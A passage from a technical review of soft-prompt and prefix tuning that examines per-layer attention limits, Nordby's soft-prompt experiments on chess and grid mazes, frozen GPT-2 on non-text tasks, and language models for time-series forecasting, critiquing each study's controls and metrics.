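The new method does not directly change the attention weights in its own layer either, so that restriction alone cannot explain why the prefix did so badly. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition within the softmax, because M also provides a more flexible correction than a short prefix.

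### The 2026 restatement

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, restates the limit precisely. For one layer, one query and a fixed set of real tokens, a prefix multiplies all the attention weights on those tokens by the same factor. The output lies on the line segment between what the real tokens and the prefix would each produce alone.

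They call this "per-layer pattern rigidity", and credit the formula to He and colleagues and the fixed ratios to Petrov and colleagues. Above the lowest layer with a prefix, the comparison is with the same layer given the same altered inputs but no prefix of its own, not with the original model. Li and colleagues conclude that "no network-level impossibility follows."

They add that the result for prefixes also holds for soft prompts when the prompt comes first and each position in the model attends only to earlier ones. The user's text then cannot affect the soft prompt, so the frozen layers turn it into the same keys and values every time, which makes it a special case of a prefix.

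This argument fails in an encoder with two or more layers, where all positions attend to one another. From the second layer on, the activations at the prompt's positions depend on the user's text. T5, the model in Lester and colleagues' original experiments, has such an encoder. Petrov and colleagues also leave open whether a soft prompt placed after the text can do more than one placed before it.

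Li and colleagues also prove that a prefix can make an attention head compute something that no setting of the head's weights could. If the input is a single token, softmax gives it an attention weight of 1 whatever the query and key matrices are. The head's output is then a linear function of the input, plus a constant if the head has one. A prefix makes the token's attention weight depend on the input, which can make the output nonlinear.

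For example, let the input be a number x, and suppose the head passes on x as its value. If the token's score with itself is 0, its score with the prefix is x, and the prefix's value is 0, the output is

$$\frac{x}{1+e^{x}}$$

This gives 0 at x = 0, about 0.27 at x = 1 and about 0.24 at x = 2, values that do not lie on a straight line. The result applies to one attention head. Full fine-tuning also changes the feed-forward steps, which can themselves produce curves.

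### Directions that a prefix can add

In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) compare prefixes with LoRA by counting the new directions in which each can move a layer's output. They train the prefix's keys and values separately, so that attracting attention does not conflict with setting the direction in which the output moves.

Suppose the vectors entering a layer are all multiples of one vector, so their values lie on one line. LoRA on the query and key matrices can only reweight these values, so the output stays on that line. LoRA on the value matrix can change the line's direction, but the values still lie on a single line. Two prefix vectors can add two new directions, and their keys can shift the outputs for one class of token toward the first direction and those for another class toward the second.

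The number of new directions LoRA can add is generally limited by its width and by the number of independent directions in the input. A prefix can add one for each of its vectors, up to the number of unused directions. Prefixes therefore have the advantage when the input is short or repetitive or when LoRA is narrow, but a wide LoRA on a varied input can add more directions than a short prefix. These counts describe the options within one layer and don't measure which tasks a model can learn.

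In their experiments, prefix tuning sometimes beat changing the weights. With a trained prefix, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 41.92% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which was higher than with LoRA or full fine-tuning. Prompt tuning brought only modest gains. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the prefix left the score at about 13%, while changing the weights lowered it to about 10%. These scores do not show whether the prefix supplied new reasoning methods or made better use of ones Qwen already had.

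### Why the universality theorems still hold

The limit is consistent with Hsu and Lai's proof that a suitable prompt can make a random transformer approximate any function in a broad class. In their model the real input is a single token with a single attention weight, so there are no ratios to preserve. The prompt vectors hold the data, and the model's attention to them can vary freely with the input.

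Their construction for f(x) = x², with stored points at 0, 0.5 and 1, shows this. The table gives the weights on the three prompt vectors, ignoring the input's attention to itself.

| Input | Weight on the point at 0 | Weight on the point at 0.5 | Weight on the point at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| x = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| x = 1 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The construction depends on attention to the prompt vectors changing with the input. In GPT-2's first layer, attention to the trained prefix's ten vectors hardly changed from one input to another. So although a prompt can approximate functions this way, that prefix did not do so in that layer.

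The formula also mixes in the original output, so Hsu and Lai raise all the prompt scores to reduce its share. At x = 0.5, if the input's score with itself is 0, raising the three prompt scores by 5 cuts the input's share of the attention from about 10% to less than 0.1%. The prefix's share λ is then almost 1, and nearly all of the output comes from the prompt. This works because the model needs the input only to choose among the stored values. Sorting a list, by contrast, requires comparing the real tokens with one another, and giving nearly all the attention to the prompt would leave almost none for those comparisons in that layer.

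Petrov and colleagues' lookup table avoids the limit in a similar way, because the user enters one token and the attention pattern is the same for all tasks.

Their later theorem covers functions of whole sequences, but Abbasi and Hooshmand note that it needs more layers for longer sequences. This is consistent with the limit, which restricts what a prefix does within one layer, not what many layers with specially chosen weights can do together.

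### In what sense the computation changes

A prompt leaves every matrix in the model unchanged, so two given vectors get the same attention score with or without the prompt. In the first layer, it also preserves the relative attention among the real tokens. But the prompt changes the vectors that later layers receive, which changes the attention patterns in those layers and the model's answer.

The computer analogy is therefore partly right. A prompt can work like a program when it holds the solution and the model only has to look it up with the user's input. When a task depends on relations between parts of that input, the model has to rely mostly on its frozen weights to compare them. A prompt can redirect those comparisons across layers, but it cannot change the rule any layer uses to match one vector with another.

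This explains why Petrov and colleagues' prefix could not reverse the sorting order in a one-layer model. Neither the algebra nor the universality theorems show whether a successful prompt in a deep model selected an existing ability or installed a new one.

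## Prompt tuning on chess games and grid mazes

If a prompt only selects abilities a model already has, a few vectors should be enough for a familiar task, while an unfamiliar task should need many or be impossible to prompt for. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, which independent researcher Ross Nordby first posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2024, bases a measurement on this expectation. Besides ordinary text, the study covers chess games and grid mazes, which look very different from the prose that makes up most of a language model's training data.

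### Distance in vectors

Nordby defines the *conditional distance* between a model and a behaviour as the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to bring the model to a given performance:

$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}$$

M is the model, D is the task data, T is the target loss, and L(M, D, n) is the loss after training a prompt of n vectors. If one vector is enough to reach T, the behaviour is "natural" to the model. If many are needed, the behaviour is distant. If no number is enough, the model may be unable to produce the behaviour in response to any input.

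Nordby chose soft prompts over LoRA and prefix tuning because the latter two intervene inside the model and might add an ability it lacked. But a soft prompt can also supply a solution, as Hsu and Lai's random transformer shows. A large distance may therefore mean either that an ability is hard to bring out or that the prompt is supplying the solution.

Few tasks have an obvious target loss, so Nordby relies mainly on a second measure, *conditional saturation*. This is the point at which another vector no longer helps by more than a small amount ε. The study prints it as

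$$S(M,D)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n+1)-L(M,D,n)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The difference is the wrong way round. When the loss falls, the left side is negative, so it is below any positive ε and every task that improves with the first vector counts as saturated at zero. The definition that fits Nordby's discussion is

$$S(M,D)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)-L(M,D,n+1)\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Even in this form, the answer depends heavily on ε. In the chess experiment with the 160-million-weight model, saturation occurs at roughly 16 vectors when ε is 0.01 and at roughly 256 when ε is 0.0001. Vector counts also aren't directly comparable across models, because each vector has 512 numbers in the smallest model and 768 in the next.

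### Repeating a phrase

Nordby used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Pythia is a family of open models trained on a large text collection called the Pile. Soft prompts had essentially no effect on ordinary text. The 410m model's loss on the Pile was 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with a 64-vector prompt. This baseline shows that adding vectors does not automatically reduce the loss.

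The easiest task was to repeat a fixed phrase over and over, whatever text came before it. The longest phrase, "the great and terrible meowster jones", is nine tokens. The table gives the 410m model's losses.

| Length of phrase | No prompt | 1 vector | 4 vectors | 16 vectors | 64 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Five tokens | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.024 |
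| Nine tokens | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |

Four vectors were enough for near-perfect repetition of a single token in all three models. Small language models are known to contain circuits that copy repeated text, so the prompt appears to select an existing copying skill, but it also has to supply the phrase, which is not in the preceding text. The distance therefore reflects both how accessible the skill is and how much content the prompt must carry. It also reflects luck in training, since with 16 vectors the model did worse on the five-token phrase than on the longer one, which Nordby attributes to unstable training.

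Another task shows how the loss can fall a lot without the model gaining the intended skill. The prompt had to make the model predict the token eight places ahead instead of the next one. The 410m model's loss dropped from 12.3 to 7.48 with one vector and 7.10 with 64. Assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. The model without a prompt did worse than that, presumably because it was confidently predicting the next token. Nordby saw no pattern in the tuned outputs and suspected that the prompts were pushing the model toward common tokens, which would lower the loss without any looking ahead.

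### Finding a path through a grid

In the maze task, the model reads an 8-by-8 grid as text and writes a route from A to B. O marks an open cell and X a blocked one. The output uses the four compass directions, D for done and U for unsolvable. Here is a smaller example in the same format:

```
O O B
A X O
O O O
Moves: W S N N E E D
```

The route starts with an invalid move west off the board, goes south and back again, then goes north and twice east to B. The first three moves are wasted. Nordby included such routes on purpose and gave the prompt two numbers, the counts of extra and invalid moves. Once training on routes of all qualities is complete, an experimenter can set both numbers to zero to ask for a direct route.

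A small network with one hidden layer of 128 units produces each prompt vector from the two numbers. Nordby trained these networks with gradient descent, instead of training the vectors directly, and kept Pythia frozen.

| Vectors | 70m | 160m | 410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.761 | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| 16 | 0.678 | 0.593 | 0.544 |
| 64 | 0.638 | 0.611 | 0.588 |

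Most of the improvement came with the first vector and probably had little to do with finding paths. With one vector, the 70m model had a loss of 1.15, and Nordby shows an output from it in which the format is reasonable but the moves have little relation to the board. If a model can reach a loss of 1.15 using almost no information from the board, then about four fifths of the 410m model's drop in loss from 3.69 to 0.544 could have come without any path-finding.

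To follow a route south, a model must connect each cell with the one below it, which comes a full row later in the text. A soft prompt has to rely mostly on the frozen weights for such comparisons. With a soft prompt of 64 vectors, the 410m model solved one maze perfectly apart from a stray line break, but it wrongly reported another as both unsolvable and done. Nordby does not give the share of mazes solved, so these two samples are the only direct evidence of how often the routes worked.

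The loss is not a substitute for that share. There are often two direct routes, and even a model that can find both cannot predict which one the test data contain. Wasted moves are even less predictable. A model that found paths perfectly would therefore still have a loss above zero, and nobody knows how far 0.544 is from that minimum.

### Predicting chess moves

For chess, Nordby trained on games from the website Lichess played in November 2023 and tested on games from December. The games were in long algebraic notation, which gives each move's starting square and destination. A game might begin e2e4 e7e6 d2d4 f8e7, which most chess books print as 1. e4 e6 2. d4 Be7. The prompt received both players' ratings, because a beginner and a master choose different moves. The model then had to predict each next token of the game.

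The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right token. The perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same loss.

| Vectors | 70m loss | 70m perplexity | 160m loss | 160m perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 19.9 | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 7.0 | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 1.41 | 4.1 |
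| 16 | 1.31 | 3.7 | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 1.11 | 3.0 | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 0.944 | 2.6 |
| 512 | 0.994 | 2.7 | 0.922 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 | 0.995 | 2.7 | 0.910 | 2.5 |

The outputs do not look like those of a model that can play chess, even though perplexity fell from 11 to 2.5. In one sample, the 160m model with 1,024 vectors continued a game between two players rated about 2,290. Its first move started from d6, an empty square that Black's queen had left earlier, and its third moved a rook from e8 to c3, which is illegal. The model also left out the space before its first move. Other samples degenerated into text such as a mix of kanji.

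### How much of the gain is formatting

A prediction has two parts. The model must expect the right kind of token, such as a digit from 1 to 8 after "e2e", and then choose among tokens of that kind. The loss is the sum of the two:

$$-\ln P(\text{token})=-\ln P(\text{kind})-\ln P(\text{token}\mid\text{kind})$$

Suppose that without a prompt, a model gives the digits a combined probability of 25%, and the right digit gets 40% of that. The right digit then has a probability of 10%, so the loss is 2.30. If a prompt raises the digits' combined probability to 100% and the right digit still gets 40% of it, the loss falls to 0.92. This accounts for almost all of the improvement in the 160m model, even though the model is no better at choosing a move.

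The study's losses do not show how much of the drop came from formatting. Formatting could explain the entire drop only if the 160m model, before tuning, assigned less than about a quarter of its probability, on average, to the right kind of token. This may well be the case, since after reading dozens of moves from one game, the model without the tuned prompt continued with punctuation, "Hello" and "BEIJING".

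A rough calculation gives another reason to doubt that the prompt brought out much chess ability. Pythia's tokenizer separates letters from digits, so an ordinary move takes four tokens. A loss of 0.910 per token comes to 3.64 per move, or a perplexity of about 38. A typical position has about 30 to 35 legal moves, so someone who knew the rules but chose among legal moves at random would predict these games about as well as the tuned model.

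Nordby similarly concludes that the model probably has no significant chess ability but has "bits and pieces of machinery" that a prompt can gradually direct toward surface features such as move format. Elsewhere, Nordby describes the result as a capability that exists but takes extreme precision to bring out fully. The sample outputs fit the first description much better.

Donoway and colleagues anticipate this problem in their work on fine-tuning. They expect a model to learn an output format early and from little information, and to learn the ability itself more slowly. They therefore advise scoring only the answer tokens or normalising the outputs. Scoring only the answer tokens does not help much in long algebraic notation, because every letter and digit belongs to the answer. To normalise the outputs, researchers could compute the probability of each legal move and rescale these probabilities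 to add up to one. Any remaining improvement would then come from choosing better moves.

### A skill in another notation

Nordby also offers another explanation in a footnote. Perhaps the model knows some chess in a format it has seen more often, but no prompt can both translate long algebraic notation into that format and bring out the skill. A poor result would then be due to the notation.

Experiments with newer models give this some support. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) found that language models made fewer illegal moves when they wrote them in the standard notation of chess books than in the coordinate style that chess engines use. It suggests that standard notation is more common in the training text. *ChessQA* (2025), a test of chess understanding, argues instead that models have almost certainly seen all the usual notations. It uses coordinates because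 they identify a move without reference to the board, whereas "Nd2" in standard notation can be ambiguous if two knights can reach d2.

The form of the input can matter even when researchers train the weights. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained a Llama model with 1.3 billion weights and a Pythia model with 140 million to play chess. Training failed on both with the standard tokenizers, which merged neighbouring pieces in the text describing the board, such as a pawn and a king, into one token. It worked once every character was a separate token. The Llama model then made legal moves 99.91% of the time and chose the best move in about 58% of positions, up from 0.6%. Junkin and Nathanson report that Pythia did consistently worse but give no figures for it.

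They also trained two networks of equal size from scratch, one on lists of moves and one on descriptions of the current position. The network trained on moves chose the best move 40% of the time, and the one trained on positions did so over 60% of the time. They attribute the gap to the extra work of reconstructing the board from the moves. Nordby's models also had to reconstruct the board, because their only input was the game so far.

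Much larger language models have trouble with that step too. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave six models with 3 to 8 billion weights a position and between one and five moves in standard notation. None ever wrote out the resulting position correctly. The test is strict, since one wrong character counts as a failure, but the result makes it seem unlikely that a 160-million-weight model has a hidden ability to play chess. Nordby's footnote is still worth testing by training soft prompts on the same games in standard notation. If they led to many more legal moves, the notation was the obstacle.

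### Limits of the experiment

Nordby ran everything on one consumer graphics card and says that limited computing power was the main obstacle. Nordby trained the chess prompts for 4,096 steps and the maze prompts for 2,048, compared with 30,000 in the original prompt-tuning experiments, and used one learning rate for all tasks. For most of the larger models in the maze task, the loss was still falling when training stopped, which may be why prompts with 64 vectors did worse than prompts with 16. Distances calculated from these unfinished runs therefore partly reflect how well the training went.

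The models were also small, so a failure at this size is weak evidence about large models. Nordby's chess models had at most 160 million weights, far below the size at which prompt tuning matched full retraining in Lester and colleagues' experiments.

The chess prompts, on the other hand, were very large. The 1,024 networks that produced the longest prompt for the 160m model had about 102 million trained parameters, nearly two thirds as many as the model itself. For each pair of ratings, they produced a prompt of 786,432 numbers, enough to hold statistics about common moves. Some of the improvement may therefore have been installed by the prompt rather than unlocked in the model. Nordby reports no results for a Pythia with random weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on pretraining.

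The most serious gap is the lack of legal-move rates. A program can instantly check whether a move is legal, and counting the legal moves at each prompt length would have shown whether the later vectors improved the model's chess or only its text.

### Later measurements

No one appears to have published a repeat of the chess or maze experiments. The closest later work on chess, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), tested six automatic methods for improving written prompts on eight frozen models. It used 559 Lichess puzzles for training and 559 for testing, gave the models a list of legal moves each time, and counted illegal moves separately.

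Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved the most, from solving 26.3% of the puzzles to 33.9%. Formatting probably explains little of this gain, because only 4.9% of the model's moves had been illegal before, and its best prompts contained examples and chess advice but no added formatting instructions. Four of the eight models did not improve significantly with any method.

The gain did not clearly carry over to play. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, from standard openings. Their average move quality did not improve significantly, and Flash Lite's illegal attempts rose from 5 in 278 to 10 in 267. Making legal moves is also a weak test of chess skill. Qwen3.8 27B made no illegal moves with its original prompt but was checkmated in 14 of 30 games.

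Two other papers use measures similar to conditional distance, but with finer units. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained weights, and found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A single soft-prompt vector for the 160m Pythia has 768 numbers, so counting whole vectors may be too coarse to distinguish the most accessible abilities. *Bits That Count* measures the information a model absorbs in training and reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one. Pythia needed hundreds of vectors for chess, which looks more like teaching, though the units are too different for a direct comparison.

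Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a distance in bits. It is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score when it has access to the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

Here T is the task, δ the target score and θ the model's weights. The program P can contain a written prompt, training examples or a LoRA, all in compressed form, so the measure puts different methods on one scale. No one can compute the true minimum, and any program that works gives only an upper limit. For Olmo3-32B, an open model, 4,358 bits were enough to reach 72.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. That is about 545 bytes, less than the size of a single vector of 768 16-bit numbers.

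Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compare pretrained weights with random ones, which Nordby's study does not do. On the same mathematics problems, the pretrained Olmo3-7B reached 67.6%, while the model with random weights reached at most 1.1%, however long the program was.

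## Frozen language models on images, proteins and time series

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretraining accounted for nearly all of Olmo3-7B's score on school mathematics problems, which are written in English. Photographs, proteins and electricity readings are very different from the text a language model learns from, so it is much less obvious that its frozen weights would help with them.

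Researchers cannot test a frozen language model on images or proteins with a soft prompt alone, because the model has no embedding for a pixel or an amino acid. They have to train at least an input layer, which turns the data into vectors, and usually an output layer, which turns the final activations into answers. The resulting score can come from the trained parts, from the architecture, which mixes and transforms the vectors even if its weights are random, or from pretraining. Only the part of the score that pretraining adds could come from something the model learned from text.

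### GPT-2 on pixels, bits and proteins

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, froze the attention and feed-forward steps of a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They called the result a Frozen Pretrained Transformer and trained only the parts around and between the frozen steps. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the trained parts were as follows.

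| Trained part | Function | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | Turns each 4-by-4 patch of pixels into a vector | 13,056 |
| Position embeddings | Mark where each patch belongs | 49,152 |
| Normalisation parameters | Rescale and shift the activations in every layer | 36,864 |
| Output layer | Turns the last vector into ten category scores | 7,680 |

The total of 106,752 is less than 0.1% of the network and would fill a soft prompt of 139 vectors. But these parts can do things that a prompt cannot. The input layer re-encodes every patch, whereas a soft prompt leaves the input's own vectors as they are. The normalisation parameters act inside every layer. If γ stands for the trained scales and H for the combined query and key matrices, the attention score for positions i and j becomes, leaving out the shifts,

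$$x_i^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,H\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,x_j$$

Unlike a prefix, these scales can change the matrix between the two vectors. Lu and colleagues describe all communication between tokens as frozen, which is true of the attention matrices but not of the attention patterns they produce.

Lu and colleagues tested the model on seven tasks. In one, the model is given five strings of 1,000 bits, then has to restore one of them with half its bits hidden. In ListOps, it computes the result of nested operations. For example, the answer to [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0] is 4. A harder version of CIFAR-10 presents each picture in grey, one pixel at a time. In the protein task, the model is given a sequence of amino acids and has to choose among 1,195 folds, the shapes that proteins take. The test proteins come from evolutionary groups absent from the training data.

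| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Frozen random weights | Fully trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a bit string | 100% | 75.8% | 100% |
| XOR of two bit strings | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 38% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.2% | 61.7% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 38.6% | 36.1% | 42% |
| Protein folds | 12.7% | 9.3% | 9% |

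Frozen GPT-2 appeared to match full training, and Lu and colleagues concluded that its attention layers may be suited to "efficient universal computation", whatever the data. However, the fully trained models were different networks, not GPT-2 with its weights unfrozen. Large transformers were hard to train on such small datasets, so the CIFAR-10 figure for full training comes from a three-layer model, and several other figures come from earlier papers on smaller models.

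The random-weights column shows how much of the score the transformer reached without pretraining. Lu and colleagues also froze an LSTM with random weights and trained the parts around it. It scored 34.4% on CIFAR-10, or 43.5% with some of the transformer's design features added. The transformer architecture therefore added 18 to 27 points over an LSTM, while language pretraining added 6.5.

The most surprising result is on proteins, where only language pretraining helped. Frozen models pretrained on photographs and on bit strings scored 7.5% and 7.8%, less than the random transformer. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because they consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. But a fully trained LSTM scored 12%, so GPT-2's 12.7% does not require knowledge from text. GPT-2's 3.4-point lead over random weights is interesting but rests on one small comparison.

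### The re-test with tuned learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Lu and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for every task except proteins. In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. They used the same 12-layer GPT-2 design throughout, chose the best rate on separate validation data, and averaged the results of three runs.

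| Task | Frozen, random weights | Frozen, pretrained | Fully trained from scratch | Fully trained from GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel at a time | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

The original learning rate had put full training at a disadvantage. On the one-pixel task, 0.001 was just below the point where the fully trained models' accuracy collapsed, and at any lower rate in the sweep they would have beaten the frozen ones. Frozen GPT-2's apparent speed advantage also disappeared, because the fully trained models reached its score in fewer steps on all four tasks.

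The ListOps scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The original code cut sequences of up to 2,000 tokens to 512 and dropped the closing brackets, which made the long problems impossible to solve properly. After Rothermel and colleagues fixed this, full training from scratch beat frozen GPT-2 by 11.5 points.

Frozen GPT-2 does not match full training, but pretraining does help a frozen model. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, frozen GPT-2 scores 66.3% and a frozen network with random weights scores 61.8%. The random network therefore achieves 92% of GPT-2's improvement over chance, and language pretraining adds the remaining 4.5 points. Training all the weights on the images would add another 11.5 points.

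The 51.8 points reflect both the trained parts and the architecture. Rothermel and colleagues did not test the trained parts without a transformer, but a rough split is possible on MNIST, where Lu and colleagues put the accuracy of a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels at 92%. Of frozen GPT-2's 88.5 points above chance, about 82 can be reached without a transformer, about 6 come from adding a random transformer with trained parts around it, and 0.5 comes from pretraining on language.

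A random network can help because it computes many fixed combinations of its inputs. Some happen to be useful, and the trained output layer can learn which. Engineers use the same idea in reservoir computing, which trains only the readout of a fixed random network. Similarly, in Genewein and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, a soft prompt used operations that an untrained transformer already performed.

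Subtracting the random network's score from pretrained GPT-2's shows how much pretraining raised the score, but not how GPT-2 gets its answers. The pretrained network may recognise a picture quite differently from the random one, even when both are right.

Pretraining helped more on some tasks than on others, adding 7.2 points on ListOps and 10.5 on the one-pixel version of CIFAR-10. The one-pixel task has 1,024 tokens per picture instead of 64, and the ListOps problems have at least 500. GPT-2 may have learned from text how to combine information across long sequences, which would be a real and very general ability. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Rothermel and colleagues also left out the protein task because the released code did not support it, so its result has not been checked in the same way.

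### Image classifiers that start from BERT

An experiment in *Better Together* (Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that text pretraining helps with images. The researchers copied the transformer layers of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, into an image classifier. They trained a new input layer for patches of pixels and tested the classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It did better with BERT's weights than when it started from random weights, both when they trained the whole network and when they froze the copied layers.

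The architecture is the same in each comparison, so the difference comes from pretraining. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to the "semantic knowledge" of language models. In their view, text and images reflect the same world, so a model trained on text about dogs has learned something that helps it recognise pictures of them.

The experiment does not establish that explanation, because BERT's weights could also help by processing sequences well in general. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers trained models on images and unmatched text together, and text on unrelated subjects brought no benefit. A similar control for BERT would pretrain one copy on text about the objects in the photographs and another on text about something else. Lu and colleagues' results provide weaker evidence. Pretraining on the bit-string task raised a frozen transformer's CIFAR-10 score by only 0.9 points, compared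 with 6.5 for pretraining on language, so practice at storing and recalling sequences does not explain the whole benefit.

### Unfamiliar text and a trained input adapter

Some text is also unfamiliar to a language model. *Input-Tuning* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning of T5-Large, whose training text was mostly English, on translation into English. Prompt tuning reached 85.8% of the fine-tuned model's score on French, 82.5% on German and 80.1% on Romanian.

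They suspected that T5 was encoding the foreign words badly. To measure how familiar a set of inputs X is, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the pretraining text and averaged the logarithms:

$$\mathrm{Fam}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\log \mathrm{count}(x_i,x_{i+1})$$

Prompt tuning came closer to fine-tuning on the more familiar languages. The researchers then varied how familiar the input was in E2E, a task in which the model describes restaurants from tables of facts. Rewriting "food[Indian]" as "food is Indian" narrowed the gap between the two methods, and replacing the English field names with French ones widened it. Moving from T5-Large to the larger, 11-billion-weight T5 raised the prompt-tuned score on E2E only from 64.5 to 65.6.

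An and colleagues therefore added an input adapter, a small network that adjusts each input vector before it reaches the frozen model:

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_iW_1)\,W_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The matrices W₁ and W₂ are trained together with a soft prompt of 100 vectors. W₂ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. The adapter might learn, for example, to move the vector for "nourriture" toward the one for "food". The table gives BLEU scores for T5-Large on E2E, DART (which covers tables on many subjects), and a task of putting logical queries into English.

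| Task | Soft prompt | Soft prompt and adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 64.5 | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| DART | 46.9 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Logical queries | 65.3 | 70.2 | 69.4 |

The adapter changes the vectors from which the model computes its queries and keys, so it can change the relative attention among input tokens in the first layer, which a soft prompt cannot do. This difference may also be relevant to Nordby's chess experiments, in which the prompts could not re-encode an unfamiliar notation.

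An and colleagues made the adapter process one token at a time because a network that saw the whole sequence might have learned to do the task by itself. Frozen T5 still has to relate the tokens to one another and write the English sentence, and it almost certainly needs its pretraining for that. The result therefore suggests that some low scores from prompt tuning come from badly encoded inputs rather than a missing ability.

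However, the adapter has about 4.2 million trained parameters at the width tested, compared with 102,400 in the soft prompt. The comparison shows that re-encoding the input helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the adapter's position and how much from its size.

### Turning signals into words

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity use. Forecasting its next values resembles predicting the next token, so many researchers tried language models. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 became popular.

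Time-LLM uses what its designers call reprogramming, and leaves every weight of the language model LLaMA frozen. It works as follows.

1. Cut the series into short patches and turn each into a vector with a trained layer.
2. Use a trained attention step to compare each patch with a reduced set of word vectors, and replace the patch with a weighted average of them.
3. Put a written description of the data in front, along with statistics about the series, and run everything through LLaMA.
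4. Turn LLaMA's outputs into a forecast with a trained linear layer.

After step 2, each patch is a mixture of vectors derived from words, so it should resemble input LLaMA can process. OneFitsAll instead applies Lu and colleagues' method to GPT-2, freezing the attention and feed-forward layers and training the position and normalisation parameters. CALF runs two copies of GPT-2, one frozen and one with LoRA, and trains them to agree.

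All three forecast well. But steps 1, 2 and 4 of Time-LLM already make up a small trained forecaster, which might forecast well without LLaMA.

### Removing the language model

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, tested this on 13 datasets, including weather, traffic, flu cases and exchange rates. For each method, they tried removing the language model, replacing it with a single attention layer, and replacing it with a single transformer block. They trained the attention layer and the block from random weights along with the rest of the forecaster.

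Each method had 26 comparisons, using two measures of error on each of 13 datasets. At least one of three alternative versions beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts make the language models look worse than they were, because the original method lost a comparison if any of the three alternatives did better. If all four versions were equally good and ranked by chance, the original would lose about 19.5 of the 26 comparisons. The OneFitsAll result is therefore what we would expect if GPT-2 made no difference. Time-LLM's 26 losses suggest that LLaMA did some harm, although removing it without a replacement lowered the average absolute error on only 8 of the 13 datasets.

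Time-LLM, which has 6.6 billion parameters, took 50 hours to train on the weather data, while the versions without LLaMA took about two minutes.

Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input to test whether the language models were using their understanding of sequences. If they were, shuffling should raise their error more than the replacements' error. On one set of hourly readings, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and the replacements' errors by 50% to 56%. On the flu data, it raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and the replacements' by 73% to 77%, so the results don't uniformly support the paper's conclusion that the language models had no special grasp of order.

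The test most like the random-weights control used CALF on eight datasets. Tan and colleagues counted how often each of four versions came first, and concluded that pretraining provides very little help. The version that started from random weights and was then trained came first in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the version with frozen random weights never did. But when the two frozen versions are compared directly, pretrained weights beat random ones on seven of the eight datasets. They lowered the mean absolute error by only 0.8% on average, and by at most 2.2%. Pretraining seems to have helped, but too little to justify the computation.

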